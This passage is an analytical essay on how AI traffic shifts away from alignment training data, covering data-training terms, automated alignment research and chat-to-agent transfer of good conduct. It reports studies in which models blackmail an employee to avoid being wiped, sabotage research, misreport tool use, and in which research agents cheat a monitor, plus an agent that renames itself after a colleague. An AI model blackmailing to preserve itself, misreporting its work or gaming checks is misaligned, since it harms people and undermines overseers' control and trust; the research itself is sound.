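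Requests can also become more varied overall without any individual user's requests becoming more varied. Suppose ten tasks each make up 3% of programmers' conversations, a different ten each make up 3% of newcomers' conversations, and neither group asks for the other's ten. The top ten tasks account for 30% of each group's conversations but only 15% of an even mix of the two. The February data show signs of this effect. The top ten made up 20.7% of conversations for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% for newer users, but only 19% overall. If all three figures come from the same sample, the two groups' top ten tasks must have differed.

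Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Across all users, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while more complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. But individuals barely changed their habits. The changes across the population were about three times as large as those within individuals, and came mainly from new users who used Copilot differently from earlier users.

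Copilot in 2024 was mostly a search assistant, and people may change their habits more when they get an agent. But if the result carries over to other chat services, a developer should expect the mix of requests to change quickly when a new audience arrives, as it did around Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements.

### How Claude Code affects the API figure

The rise from 28% to 33% on the API is hard to interpret because Anthropic labels each of Claude Code's small API calls as a separate task. Suppose the wholesaler's programmer asks Claude Code to fix the billing bug. If the whole job were labeled once, it would produce one record of correcting errors in software, but if it were split into ten calls, it might produce four records of reading code, three of testing, two of correcting errors and one of querying a database.

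This splitting gives coding more weight in the sample and spreads the job's records over several labels, some of them outside the top ten. Anthropic says this spreading is why concentration on the API stayed roughly flat after November even though the API was receiving much more coding work.

A formula shows how much this could hide. Suppose Claude Code makes up a fraction *f* of API records, and the ten most common tasks account for a fraction *g* of its records and *h* of all other API records. The ten tasks' overall share is then *f* × *g* + (1 − *f*) × *h*. Suppose also that *f* grew from 10% to 40% between November and February, while the list of ten tasks stayed the same.

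- If *g* was 24% in both months, *h* must have risen from about 33% to 39%.
- If *g* was 45% in both months, *h* must have fallen from about 31% to 25%.

Both cases produce the published totals of 32% and 33%, so those totals can't show whether the rest of the API's traffic became noticeably more uniform or more varied. Anthropic's explanation implies a low *g*, which makes the first case more likely.

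A few automated customers can also make requests more concentrated. Hicke and Tomlinson compared their Copilot data with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found huge spikes of prompts built from identical templates for jobs such as translation. They left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these spikes. If one company sends the same template a million times, every other kind of request makes up a smaller share of the total, even if people send as many unusual requests as before.

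### Why a fixed list shows few new tasks

Almost every task in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in an earlier sample, and far fewer tasks were new than in November. The share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks also stayed close to 49%.

A running count of new tasks slows down even when behaviour stays the same, because common tasks are usually counted early and rarer ones take longer to appear. The count had not exhausted the list of 17,659 tasks, though many of those are physical work that nobody would give to a chatbot.

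The larger problem is that a classifier that has to choose from the list will give a new kind of request the closest existing label. If someone tells a personal agent to watch their internet bill for months, the label might be "reviewing accounts" or "comparing prices". The wholesaler's question about how to word a reminder could get the same label as a request for an agent to send it. The February result is decent evidence that few new occupational subjects had appeared, but it provides almost no evidence about new ways of working.

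One remedy is to allow the answer "none of these" and track how often the classifier uses it. Another is to build categories from the requests. In its June edition, Anthropic uses such categories alongside the O\*NET tasks, and also sorts conversations into more than 30 kinds of output. Categories built from requests can reveal a use that nobody expected, but someone has to match each month's categories to the previous month's. Otherwise, an old use can look new just because the model described it differently.

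Seegmiller and Preum compared prompts without sorting them into categories. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They compared the embeddings of 1,000 prompts from the training data with those of 1,000 later prompts, and used random samples to see how much difference chance alone would produce. This method can detect changes that nobody thought to name in advance. However, the similarity score they found most useful also falls when an old topic becomes more popular, so a low score doesn't prove that anything is new. They also used only the first message of each conversation, which would miss most of what happens in an agent's session.

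To look for novelty specifically, a developer could measure the distance from each recent request to its closest match in an older sample. Suppose the developer sets a cutoff so that only 1% of other requests from the older period are farther than that from their closest match, and finds that 3% of recent requests are. The extra two percentage points are a rough estimate of how much traffic has become unlike the earlier requests.

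Comparing recent requests with the alignment training data instead would give an estimate of the uncovered share, *U*. For agents, the comparison should include tools, permissions and files as well as the user's words. Someone would also have to read a sample of the distant requests, because the embedding model can place a recipe question in an unfamiliar language far from the training data even though the difference doesn't matter.

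### The same share of more traffic

If one request in ten million is of a certain kind, a service that handles 100 million requests a day gets about 10 of them daily and one that handles a billion gets about 100, even though their share of traffic is the same.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually test models on hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. A random test set of 1,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of containing a given one-in-ten-million case. A developer would need to sample about 30 million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Developers can write tests for the rare cases they think of, but they are very unlikely to find the others in a small random sample.

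Models almost certainly encounter more rare cases than they used to, because use has grown so quickly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's user base alone doubled between January and mid-February 2026. This growth alone isn't very alarming, because if the mix of requests and the model's conduct stay the same, misconduct grows only as fast as useful work. More traffic also gives the developer more examples of each rare case to learn from, provided it can find them.

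AI agents' output becomes harder for people to check as its volume grows. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If the agents produce twice as much next year, employees won't have twice as long to read it, so they will probably miss a larger share of the rare cases.

### How task length changes the odds

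The longer a task is, the more likely it is to include something unusual. If each step independently has a probability *q* of presenting an unusual situation, a task of *n* steps includes at least one such situation with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses a *q* of 0.1%.

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one unusual situation | Average number per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
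| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |

The share of unusual steps is 0.1% in every row, but the share of tasks that contain one rises from 1% to 63%.

Under the same assumptions, longer tasks don't produce more unusual situations per step. Ten tasks of 100 steps also have a 63% chance of including at least one. But with ten short tasks, a person can check the result after each one. In a single long task, the agent may build hundreds of steps on a bad choice before anyone sees it. Anthropic reports that human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less reason to step in.

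The formula unrealistically assumes that every step carries the same risk and that unusual steps occur independently of one another. For example, once an agent finds that the wholesaler's customer database is corrupted, every later step that uses the database is unusual too. If unusual steps always came in blocks of ten but still made up 0.1% of all steps, only about 10% of 1,000-step tasks would contain any.

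Risk also varies between tasks. If half of all tasks carried no risk and the other half carried a 0.2% risk per step, about 43% of 1,000-step tasks would include something unusual. The 63% figure is therefore probably too high, because it applies the same average risk to every task. But if risk grows as an agent gets further from its original instructions, a rate measured on short tasks would understate the risk of long ones.

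Researchers have had the same difficulty with agents' failures. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent might have a roughly constant failure rate over a task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord offered this as a baseline and concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

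*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data can't establish this either. Even if each task has a constant failure rate, the average rate across easy and hard tasks appears to fall with length, because the successes on long tasks come disproportionately from the easy ones. Repeating the same task gives more information. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The chance of failure therefore seems to depend heavily on the particular task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also concludes that errors at different steps are correlated, and that models treating them as independent are systematically wrong. These findings concern failures, and an agent can handle an unusual situation well, but there is little reason to expect unusual situations to be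 spread more evenly than failures.

A task can also be long because the agent has trouble with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In one of its examples, an agent in a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

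That run contained 98 actions but made only two changes outside the agent, the new account name and the misdirected message. The formula would count each turn of waiting as another chance to meet something new, even though the agent was stuck in one bad situation.

### The longest Claude Code turns

Anthropic found that the typical Claude Code turn stayed short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and that nearly every percentile below the 99th remained fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from the middle of January. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, describes a rebound after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

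The rise shows that very long turns were becoming a larger share of all turns. It was steady across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. The decline coincided with the doubling of the user base, so it doesn't show that people had stopped giving Claude long jobs.

Suppose Claude Code handled a million turns a day and 1,000 of them lasted more than 45 minutes. If new users added another million turns, all of them short, the share of long turns would drop from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length would fall. If the new users also started a few long turns, the number of long turns would rise while the percentile still fell.

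Anthropic also suggests that after the holidays people swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work, which could reduce the actual number of long turns. The percentile alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a daily count of turns longer than 45 minutes would show whether the number had fallen.

Minutes are also a poor measure of how many choices an agent makes. The same work can take less time with Anthropic's Fast Mode, which generates text 2.5 times as quickly, or more time if a set of tests runs slowly. Still, eight-hour Codex requests have also increased, so some users are probably giving agents longer jobs. Those users matter more than their share of turns suggests, because a 45-minute turn lasts 60 times as long as the median one and may contain many times as many actions.

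### Do more tools mean more new situations?

Ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls, and twenty tools allow 3.2 million. Each sequence can also involve different files, people and permissions. No training set can include more than a tiny fraction of these combinations, so almost everything an agent with many tools does will arguably be new to it.

But most combinations need no new judgement. An agent faces the same choices whether it reads the wholesaler's invoices before or after its bank statements. Many rules, such as not deleting files without permission, apply to each action regardless of what came before it. The dominance of software engineering in Anthropic's API sample also shows that people don't combine tools at random.

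Some combinations of tools do create a new problem, such as the lookup, export and email that together leak a customer's data. Even then, a developer could record five properties of each tool instead of counting every tool separately: whether it reads private data, reads text from strangers, sends something out, spends money or makes a permanent change. An agent's tools can combine these properties in only 32 ways, however many tools it has, and a developer could train on many examples of each combination.

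These properties leave out some of what makes a situation difficult, such as who authorized the action and why. The Alex Turner agent used two ordinary tools, a chat program and its user administration page. Probably nobody writing training scenarios imagined an agent renaming itself after the person it was supposed to contact. But the agent broke an old rule against altering accounts when the task doesn't call for it, and a human employee would see that without special training about renamed accounts.

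This case partly supports both sides. The situation was new and the agent handled it badly, but it needed to apply a familiar rule rather than learn a new one. Counting possible combinations therefore greatly exaggerates how much new training agents need, though it shows why developers can't rely on examples alone.

A more useful count would have reviewers read real sessions, mark each point where a careful employee would stop and think, and check whether the alignment data contains a similar choice. Repeating this every few months would show whether agents face more such choices per task and whether a growing share of them has no close match in that data.

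## Judging how quickly training can follow the traffic

When reviewers find a transcript in which a model faces a choice that the alignment data doesn't prepare it for, the developer has to check whether it may use the transcript, build tasks that pose the same choice, decide how to score the model's attempts, train the model and release it. Training is probably one of the quicker steps.

### From a new request to a new model

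It can take only hours to notice a change in a common kind of request. In its June report, Anthropic tracks groups of requests by hour and finds that recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. A new kind of request takes longer to spot, because enough people have to make it for the group to pass the privacy threshold, and the classifier must not put it in an existing category.

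Getting users' permission to train on their chats can take weeks. In late August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers for this permission, and existing users had until 8 October to decide. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the choice applies only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions. If Anthropic noticed an interesting pattern in old chats, it therefore couldn't use the new terms to train on them.

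It is harder to estimate how long it takes to create tasks and scoring. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists as future work a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Since a well-equipped laboratory still wants such a tool, creating tests probably takes a lot of human effort. Training can be very quick once the tests exist. Chen and colleagues trained small models for about 30 minutes per attempt.

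The last delay is the wait for a new model to be released. OpenAI's API documentation lists dated versions of its main models: GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 13 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December, GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The gaps between them range from 4 to 14 weeks and average about 9. These dates don't show when OpenAI settled each model's alignment data or how much of that data was new, so a model released in April could have learned its behavior mostly from examples written the previous year.

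A new release doesn't reach all traffic either. In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. If the wholesaler's programmer wrote that version into the billing program, the program will keep using it until someone changes the code or OpenAI withdraws it. Until then, the requests can change while the model's training stays the same.

### What developers may train on

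Anthropic may train on chats and Claude Code sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless the user opts out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that users previously had to opt in. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company doesn't train on incognito chats. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training, but not out of training runs already in progress.

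ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic train on chats from users who have opted out if the users submit them as feedback or the chats are flagged for safety review. The safety-review exception could help with conduct that a classifier already recognizes as suspicious. It would rarely help with an agent that quietly accepted a subscription to get cheaper boxes, because nothing in that session looks like a user breaking the rules.

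OpenAI also lets consumers opt out, and it doesn't train on temporary chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes a separate Codex setting for training on "full environments", which the ordinary ChatGPT setting doesn't change. An agent's choice often depends on its files and tools, so a developer without them may be unable to recreate the situation, even if it knows what the user typed.

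By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business data. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes a similar restriction at Anthropic, and under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* a business can allow training by joining the Development Partner Program.

| Data | May the developer train on it? | How long does the developer keep it? |
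|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| Claude API | Only if the customer opts in | Usually up to 30 days |
| Claude Enterprise | Only if the customer opts in | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a limit or deletes it |
| OpenAI API, ordinary text requests | Only if the customer opts in | Usually up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse |
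| OpenAI Agents API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in those logs, and until deletion for saved sessions |

AI companies can't always train on the data they keep. For example, OpenAI may hold a company's agent sessions until someone deletes them but have no right to train on them. Both companies also keep some data for longer than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

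### Whether business growth hides traffic from developers

Growth in business use can reduce the share of traffic a developer may train on. Suppose consumers make 60% of a service's requests, businesses make 40%, and 70% of consumer requests come from people who allow training. If the developer may not train on business requests, it may train on 42% of its traffic. If businesses grow to 60% of traffic, that share falls to 28%.

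A smaller share can still mean more examples. If total traffic doubled over the same period, the number of requests open to training would rise by a third. The developer would have enough text overall but too few requests of particular kinds. If the wholesaler's programmer uses Claude Code from a Pro account with the training setting on, Anthropic may learn from the session, but not from the billing program's unattended API requests.

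Developers can learn about business traffic without training on it. The Economic Index reports that API requests for cold emails and automated trading have grown, and a developer can use that description to write its own sales and trading tasks. The main drawback is that such descriptions leave out detail. If half the customer records in a group labelled "drafting sales emails" included notes about divorces, for example, the label wouldn't show it.

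The 30-day limit on most API data also makes it hard to tell whether a situation is new or had gone unnoticed. If someone thinks of a question in July, the requests from May are usually gone, and only the categories that somebody chose in May remain.

Some large customers have also arranged for a developer to keep none of their data. These customers probably include many banks, hospitals and law firms, whose requests raise difficult questions about privacy. But under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), which took effect on 9 June, even these customers must accept 30 days of retention to use the company's Mythos-class models, which are among the most capable. Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests.

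This gives Anthropic's automated systems a better view of potential misuse, but it doesn't make the data available for training. By default, no employee can read the data. When customers use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the data stays with the cloud provider. As business use grows, more traffic therefore goes through channels where developers can learn the least from it, though they can still count it and check it for abuse.

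### Building practice tasks in bulk

Developers can create training tasks without waiting for real requests. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, described how it did this in its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open model. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used models to generate over 20,000 more, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and working down to particular applications. Models then created agents with different sets of tools, wrote tasks for them, and simulated both the users and the tools. Another model checked each attempt against a written list of requirements, and Moonshot kept only the successful attempts.

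DeepSeek used a similar approach for V3.2, released in December 2025. Its report describes about 85,000 agent tasks. Most involved searching the web or repairing code, but 4,417 came from 1,827 environments that an agent had built for more general work, such as planning a trip within a budget. DeepSeek looked for tasks that were hard to complete but easy to check.

Numbers like these make it plausible that a developer could cover a new office program in training within weeks of deciding to. They don't show how closely the invented tools resemble real ones. A simulated accounts program probably has clean records and a customer who answers promptly, whereas the wholesaler's has three spellings of the same company and a 2019 note telling the reader to ask a colleague.

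The requirement that tasks be easy to check also affects which tasks get built. Checking that a trip costs less than the limit is much easier than checking whether an agent should have told the traveller that the cheap hotel had a history of cancelling bookings.

### Learning from live use

A product can also provide training data directly. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, explained how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day. About every two hours, Cursor released a version, recorded which suggestions users accepted, and trained the next version on the results. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms.

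Cursor's example reward gives 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, subtracts 0.25 for a rejected one and gives nothing for silence. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

This is far quicker than a nine-week release cycle, but it works because each request is short and the user answers within seconds. If a reminder from the wholesaler's agent offends a customer, that feedback may arrive weeks later or never. Acceptance is also a poor measure of conduct. Someone who hasn't read a piece of code closely may accept it even if it copies customers' passwords into a log.

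Real conversations can be more useful for testing than for scoring. In December 2025, OpenAI described evaluations that remove the model's last reply from a past conversation, have a new model write a replacement, and check it for misconduct. Because the conversations are real, the tests can follow changes in traffic almost automatically and give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI used them to find that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web tool as a calculator while presenting the work as a search.

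Replaying an agent's session is harder because, once the new model chooses a different command, the old session doesn't contain the computer's response to it. The developer then needs a copy of the files and tools, or a simulation of them. The data terms also mostly limit these tests to consumers' conversations.

### Covering skills without covering conduct

Most of these methods teach a model to finish tasks. A developer that built 500 environments for accounts software could reasonably say that its training covered accounts work, but the training might have covered only the skill of doing that work.

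Suppose an agent in one environment has to send reminders for ten overdue invoices. The simplest score gives a point for each reminder sent. If one customer has disputed the bill, an agent that sends all ten reminders gets full marks, while one that holds back the disputed reminder and asks the owner gets nine points, so the environment teaches the agent to ignore the dispute.

The same environment can cover the agent's conduct if someone adds the right checks. The agent might lose points for opening the payroll folder, inventing a legal threat or reporting that it sent a reminder when the email bounced. Adding these checks could take much less work than building a second environment, but someone has to think of them, and they are harder to score than a count of emails.

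Each kind of request can therefore have two coverage figures, one for skills and one for conduct. If 90% of traffic resembles tasks the model has practised but only 60% resembles situations in which its conduct was scored during training, the model will seem ready for 30% of traffic that its alignment training has barely covered. Skill training may widen this gap, because more people will give an agent their accounts once it handles accounts well.

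### Automated fixes for ten failures

Agents can now do some of the alignment work too. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. Chen and colleagues then ran a larger test in which agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of small open models.

Each run began with four agents that surveyed earlier research. Five more agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on one failure. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. The monitor rejected shortcuts such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. Approved methods were used to train the small model on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read each other's results before trying again. A search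 lasted up to 48 hours.

If a model scores *b* before training and *s* afterwards, on a test where 1 is perfect, the method has closed (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) of the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of it. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by doing very well on one test and ignoring another.

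The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They closed 79% for prompt injection, 57% for privacy violations and only 26% for sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. For every failure, the best method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

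When agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't generalize. A developer facing a new kind of misconduct therefore needs several good tests for it before an automated search is very useful, and writing those tests may take longer than the search.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents passed the best human idea for each failure after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The result is still good evidence that cheap, repeated attempts can do much of this work.

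In the experiment closest to a developer's real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The comparison overstates Sonnet 5's result, which looks like most of a company's alignment work done in two and a half days. The early model had already learned from some alignment data, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the score on Petri, the automated audit used to compare the two versions. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its normal alignment training, but that training has to prepare a model for far more than these ten failures.

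The method also depends on the developer already knowing what is wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. Some failures may appear only in jobs that last for days, so developers can't try 150 fixes for them in a weekend. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than skill, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't test whether the fixes survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to add new skills.

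A monitor also found the research agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but catching them was easier because the agents usually wrote down what they were doing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that because much alignment work has no clear test, automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. That objection is stronger for deciding what an agent owes to a customer who is disputing a bill than for a well-measured failure such as prompt injection.

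### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how much these delays could matter. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the alignment data covers all traffic on the day the developer settles it. Each month, 3% of the traffic that is still covered moves to kinds of request that were absent from the data. After *t* months, the uncovered share is

*U* = 1 − 0.97ᵗ.

Expected failures per request are *U* times the failure rate on uncovered requests, which the last column assumes to be one in a thousand.

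| Months since the developer settled the data | Uncovered share | Expected failures there, per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 59 |
| 4 | 11.5% | 115 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 167 |
| 8 | 21.6% | 216 |

Suppose the developer finalizes the training data four months before a release and replaces the model four months after it. The uncovered share would rise from 11.5% at release to 21.6% at replacement, averaging about 16.7%. If the developer released a new model every two months instead, the average would fall to 14.1%. If it kept the four-month cycle but cut the preparation before each release from four months to two, the average would fall to 11.4%.

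Cutting preparation time by two months therefore helps about twice as much as shortening the release cycle by two months. Preparation time makes the data older for every request, but a longer release cycle affects requests early in the cycle much less than those at the end. This is a reason to care about slow steps such as writing tests, even at a company that releases models often.

Lowering the failure rate can help as much as updating the training sooner. If better general training halved the failure rate on requests that the training didn't cover, the model would produce 108 failures per million after eight months, slightly fewer than the original model produced after four. How far training can achieve that depends on whether good conduct carries over to new situations.

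For an established product, 3% a month is probably too high an estimate of the shift into kinds of request that are wholly absent from the data. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell by 14 percentage points in six months, or a little over two a month, and mostly familiar kinds of work replaced it. But 3% could be far too low in the month after a company launches something like Dots.

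The model also assumes that each new dataset covers all the traffic. If developers repeatedly miss the same business traffic because they aren't allowed to read it, the gap won't close at each release, and the uncovered traffic will accumulate.

### How much warning staff can give

AI companies' own employees usually get new tools first and use them most, so their requests can give developers some notice of how other users' requests may change. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting barely used Codex in January 2026. By early April, it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within a month of that, about 75%.

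If customers changed that quickly, the whole shift could happen between two releases and a developer could miss it. In the earlier hypothetical case, where training covers all chat but only half of agent work, a 55-point rise in the agents' share would cut coverage by 27.5 points in a month, compared with 3 points in the simple model.

Customers as a whole will probably change more slowly. OpenAI's departments changed during a company-wide push that included staff training sessions, whereas other companies will start at different times. OpenAI's business customers used Codex in June 2026 much as its own staff had in the second half of 2025, which suggests that the staff were roughly six to twelve months ahead. That is longer than any gap between the listed GPT-5 versions and might be enough time to build training for the change.

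Anthropic's employees have changed how they work just as quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents' combined hours first exceeded employees' hours in March, and that five months later the ratio reached six to one. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents, such as monitoring their work, rose from 10% to 22%. If customers do the same, models will receive many more requests about supervising other models, work that few people did in 2024.

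Staff are also easier to study. A developer can ask its employees why they stopped an agent halfway through a job, which it usually can't do with API customers whose requests it may not read. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and examined internal Claude Code data.

But the employees of an AI company are unusual users. OpenAI's staff can use its models without limits, share tips constantly and know the models well. In the week to 11 June, 28.6% of them ran at least five Codex agents at once, while most outside users ran only one at a time. Much of their work is building AI, so their requests are skewed towards research and software. One Anthropic design team that used to write short website copy now writes prompts and tests for Claude, which few design teams elsewhere will ever do.

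Anthropic and other companies also face different pressures. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Other companies have to fit agents around old software, regulators and reluctant colleagues. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews covering 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. Such reorganization generally takes longer than installing an agent, and it may produce requests that depend on how a particular factory or hospital divides its work.

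Early access gives a developer little notice of the harder requests that a new model prompts. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. If customers do the same, some new requests will arrive on release day, after the developer has finished training the model.

Staff also know what a model tends to get wrong, and most are trying to make it work. They rarely encounter the agent as the wholesaler's customers do, when they receive a demand from it for money they don't think they owe. A developer can learn early from its employees how people run ten agents at once, but it will need other sources to learn about the thief who sends a fake change of bank details, or the tired bookkeeper who approves it.

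## Testing whether behaviour trained in chat carries over to agents

Some requests will fall outside developers' training however quickly they update it. The harm these requests cause depends on *m*(uncovered), the rate of misconduct on requests unlike anything in the alignment data. No developer appears to have published this rate for real traffic, but experiments can estimate part of it. The rate is the share of uncovered requests that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, multiplied by the probability that it misbehaves when it has one. Researchers usually design tests so that every run offers an opportunity, so their results estimate only the second factor.

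A test result of 22% therefore applies only to jobs that contain a temptation similar to the one tested, not to all customers' jobs. If one agent job in 10,000 contained one, the model would misbehave in 22 jobs per million. Training that cut the test result to 1% would reduce that to one job per million, even if the training data covered no more traffic than before.

### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

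Kutasov and colleagues used three fictional tests in which Claude worked as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one blackmail scenario, the agent learns from emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for bad conduct: Claude 4's alignment data might have included too little agent work, alignment training might have accidentally rewarded the conduct, or training on skills might have taught it. They settled mainly on the shortage of agent work, because almost all the alignment data came from chats without tools, which had been enough only while people mostly used the models for chat.

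As a check, researchers ran reinforcement learning on several versions of one of Anthropic's smaller models. Even the version trained without special alignment documents behaved better as training went on. If alignment training had been rewarding misconduct, that version should have behaved worse. This is decent evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the run used only environments meant to teach harmlessness and couldn't show what a long run of coding tasks might teach.

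### Ten thousand examples of good conduct

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations very similar to the tests reduced its average misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted doing so, and trained the model on those.

They then changed how the assistant explained its choices. When generating new examples, they instructed Claude to think about ethics, honesty and human oversight, then removed those instructions before training. In one resulting transcript, the assistant declines to alter performance data, describes doing so as falsifying records, and decides to raise its objection openly. Training on examples like this cut misconduct to about 3%.

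The last dataset looked much less like the tests. In its chats, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the AI uses no tools and has nothing at stake. In one, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests different levels of approval for different actions.

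| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size in tokens | Average misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios with good actions | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

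Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data, about 28 times as much. This is the best evidence that behaviour learned in chat can carry over to an agent with tools.

But the quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly better than with no extra training. This may help explain why a large amount of ordinary chat data hadn't prepared the Claude 4 models for the same tests. A developer can't assume that chat training will carry over to agents just because there is a lot of it.

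### Documents, stories and tools that nobody used

The documents about Claude's constitution and the stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. A large, carefully built set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test and come from a different starting model, so they aren't comparable with the averages in the table.

Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none involved blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues emphasized characters who set boundaries and stay calm, but they don't know whether this emphasis mattered or any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

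Training on the documents didn't remove every inconsistency. Models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. This gap could matter in business use, where companies often give an assistant their own brand name, because Claude also behaved worse under other names.

The experiment most relevant to coverage started with environments in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's words but added descriptions of tools and more varied, complex system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). Although the tools were useless for the request, mixing in these environments made the model improve faster on the agent tests. The gain was small but statistically significant.

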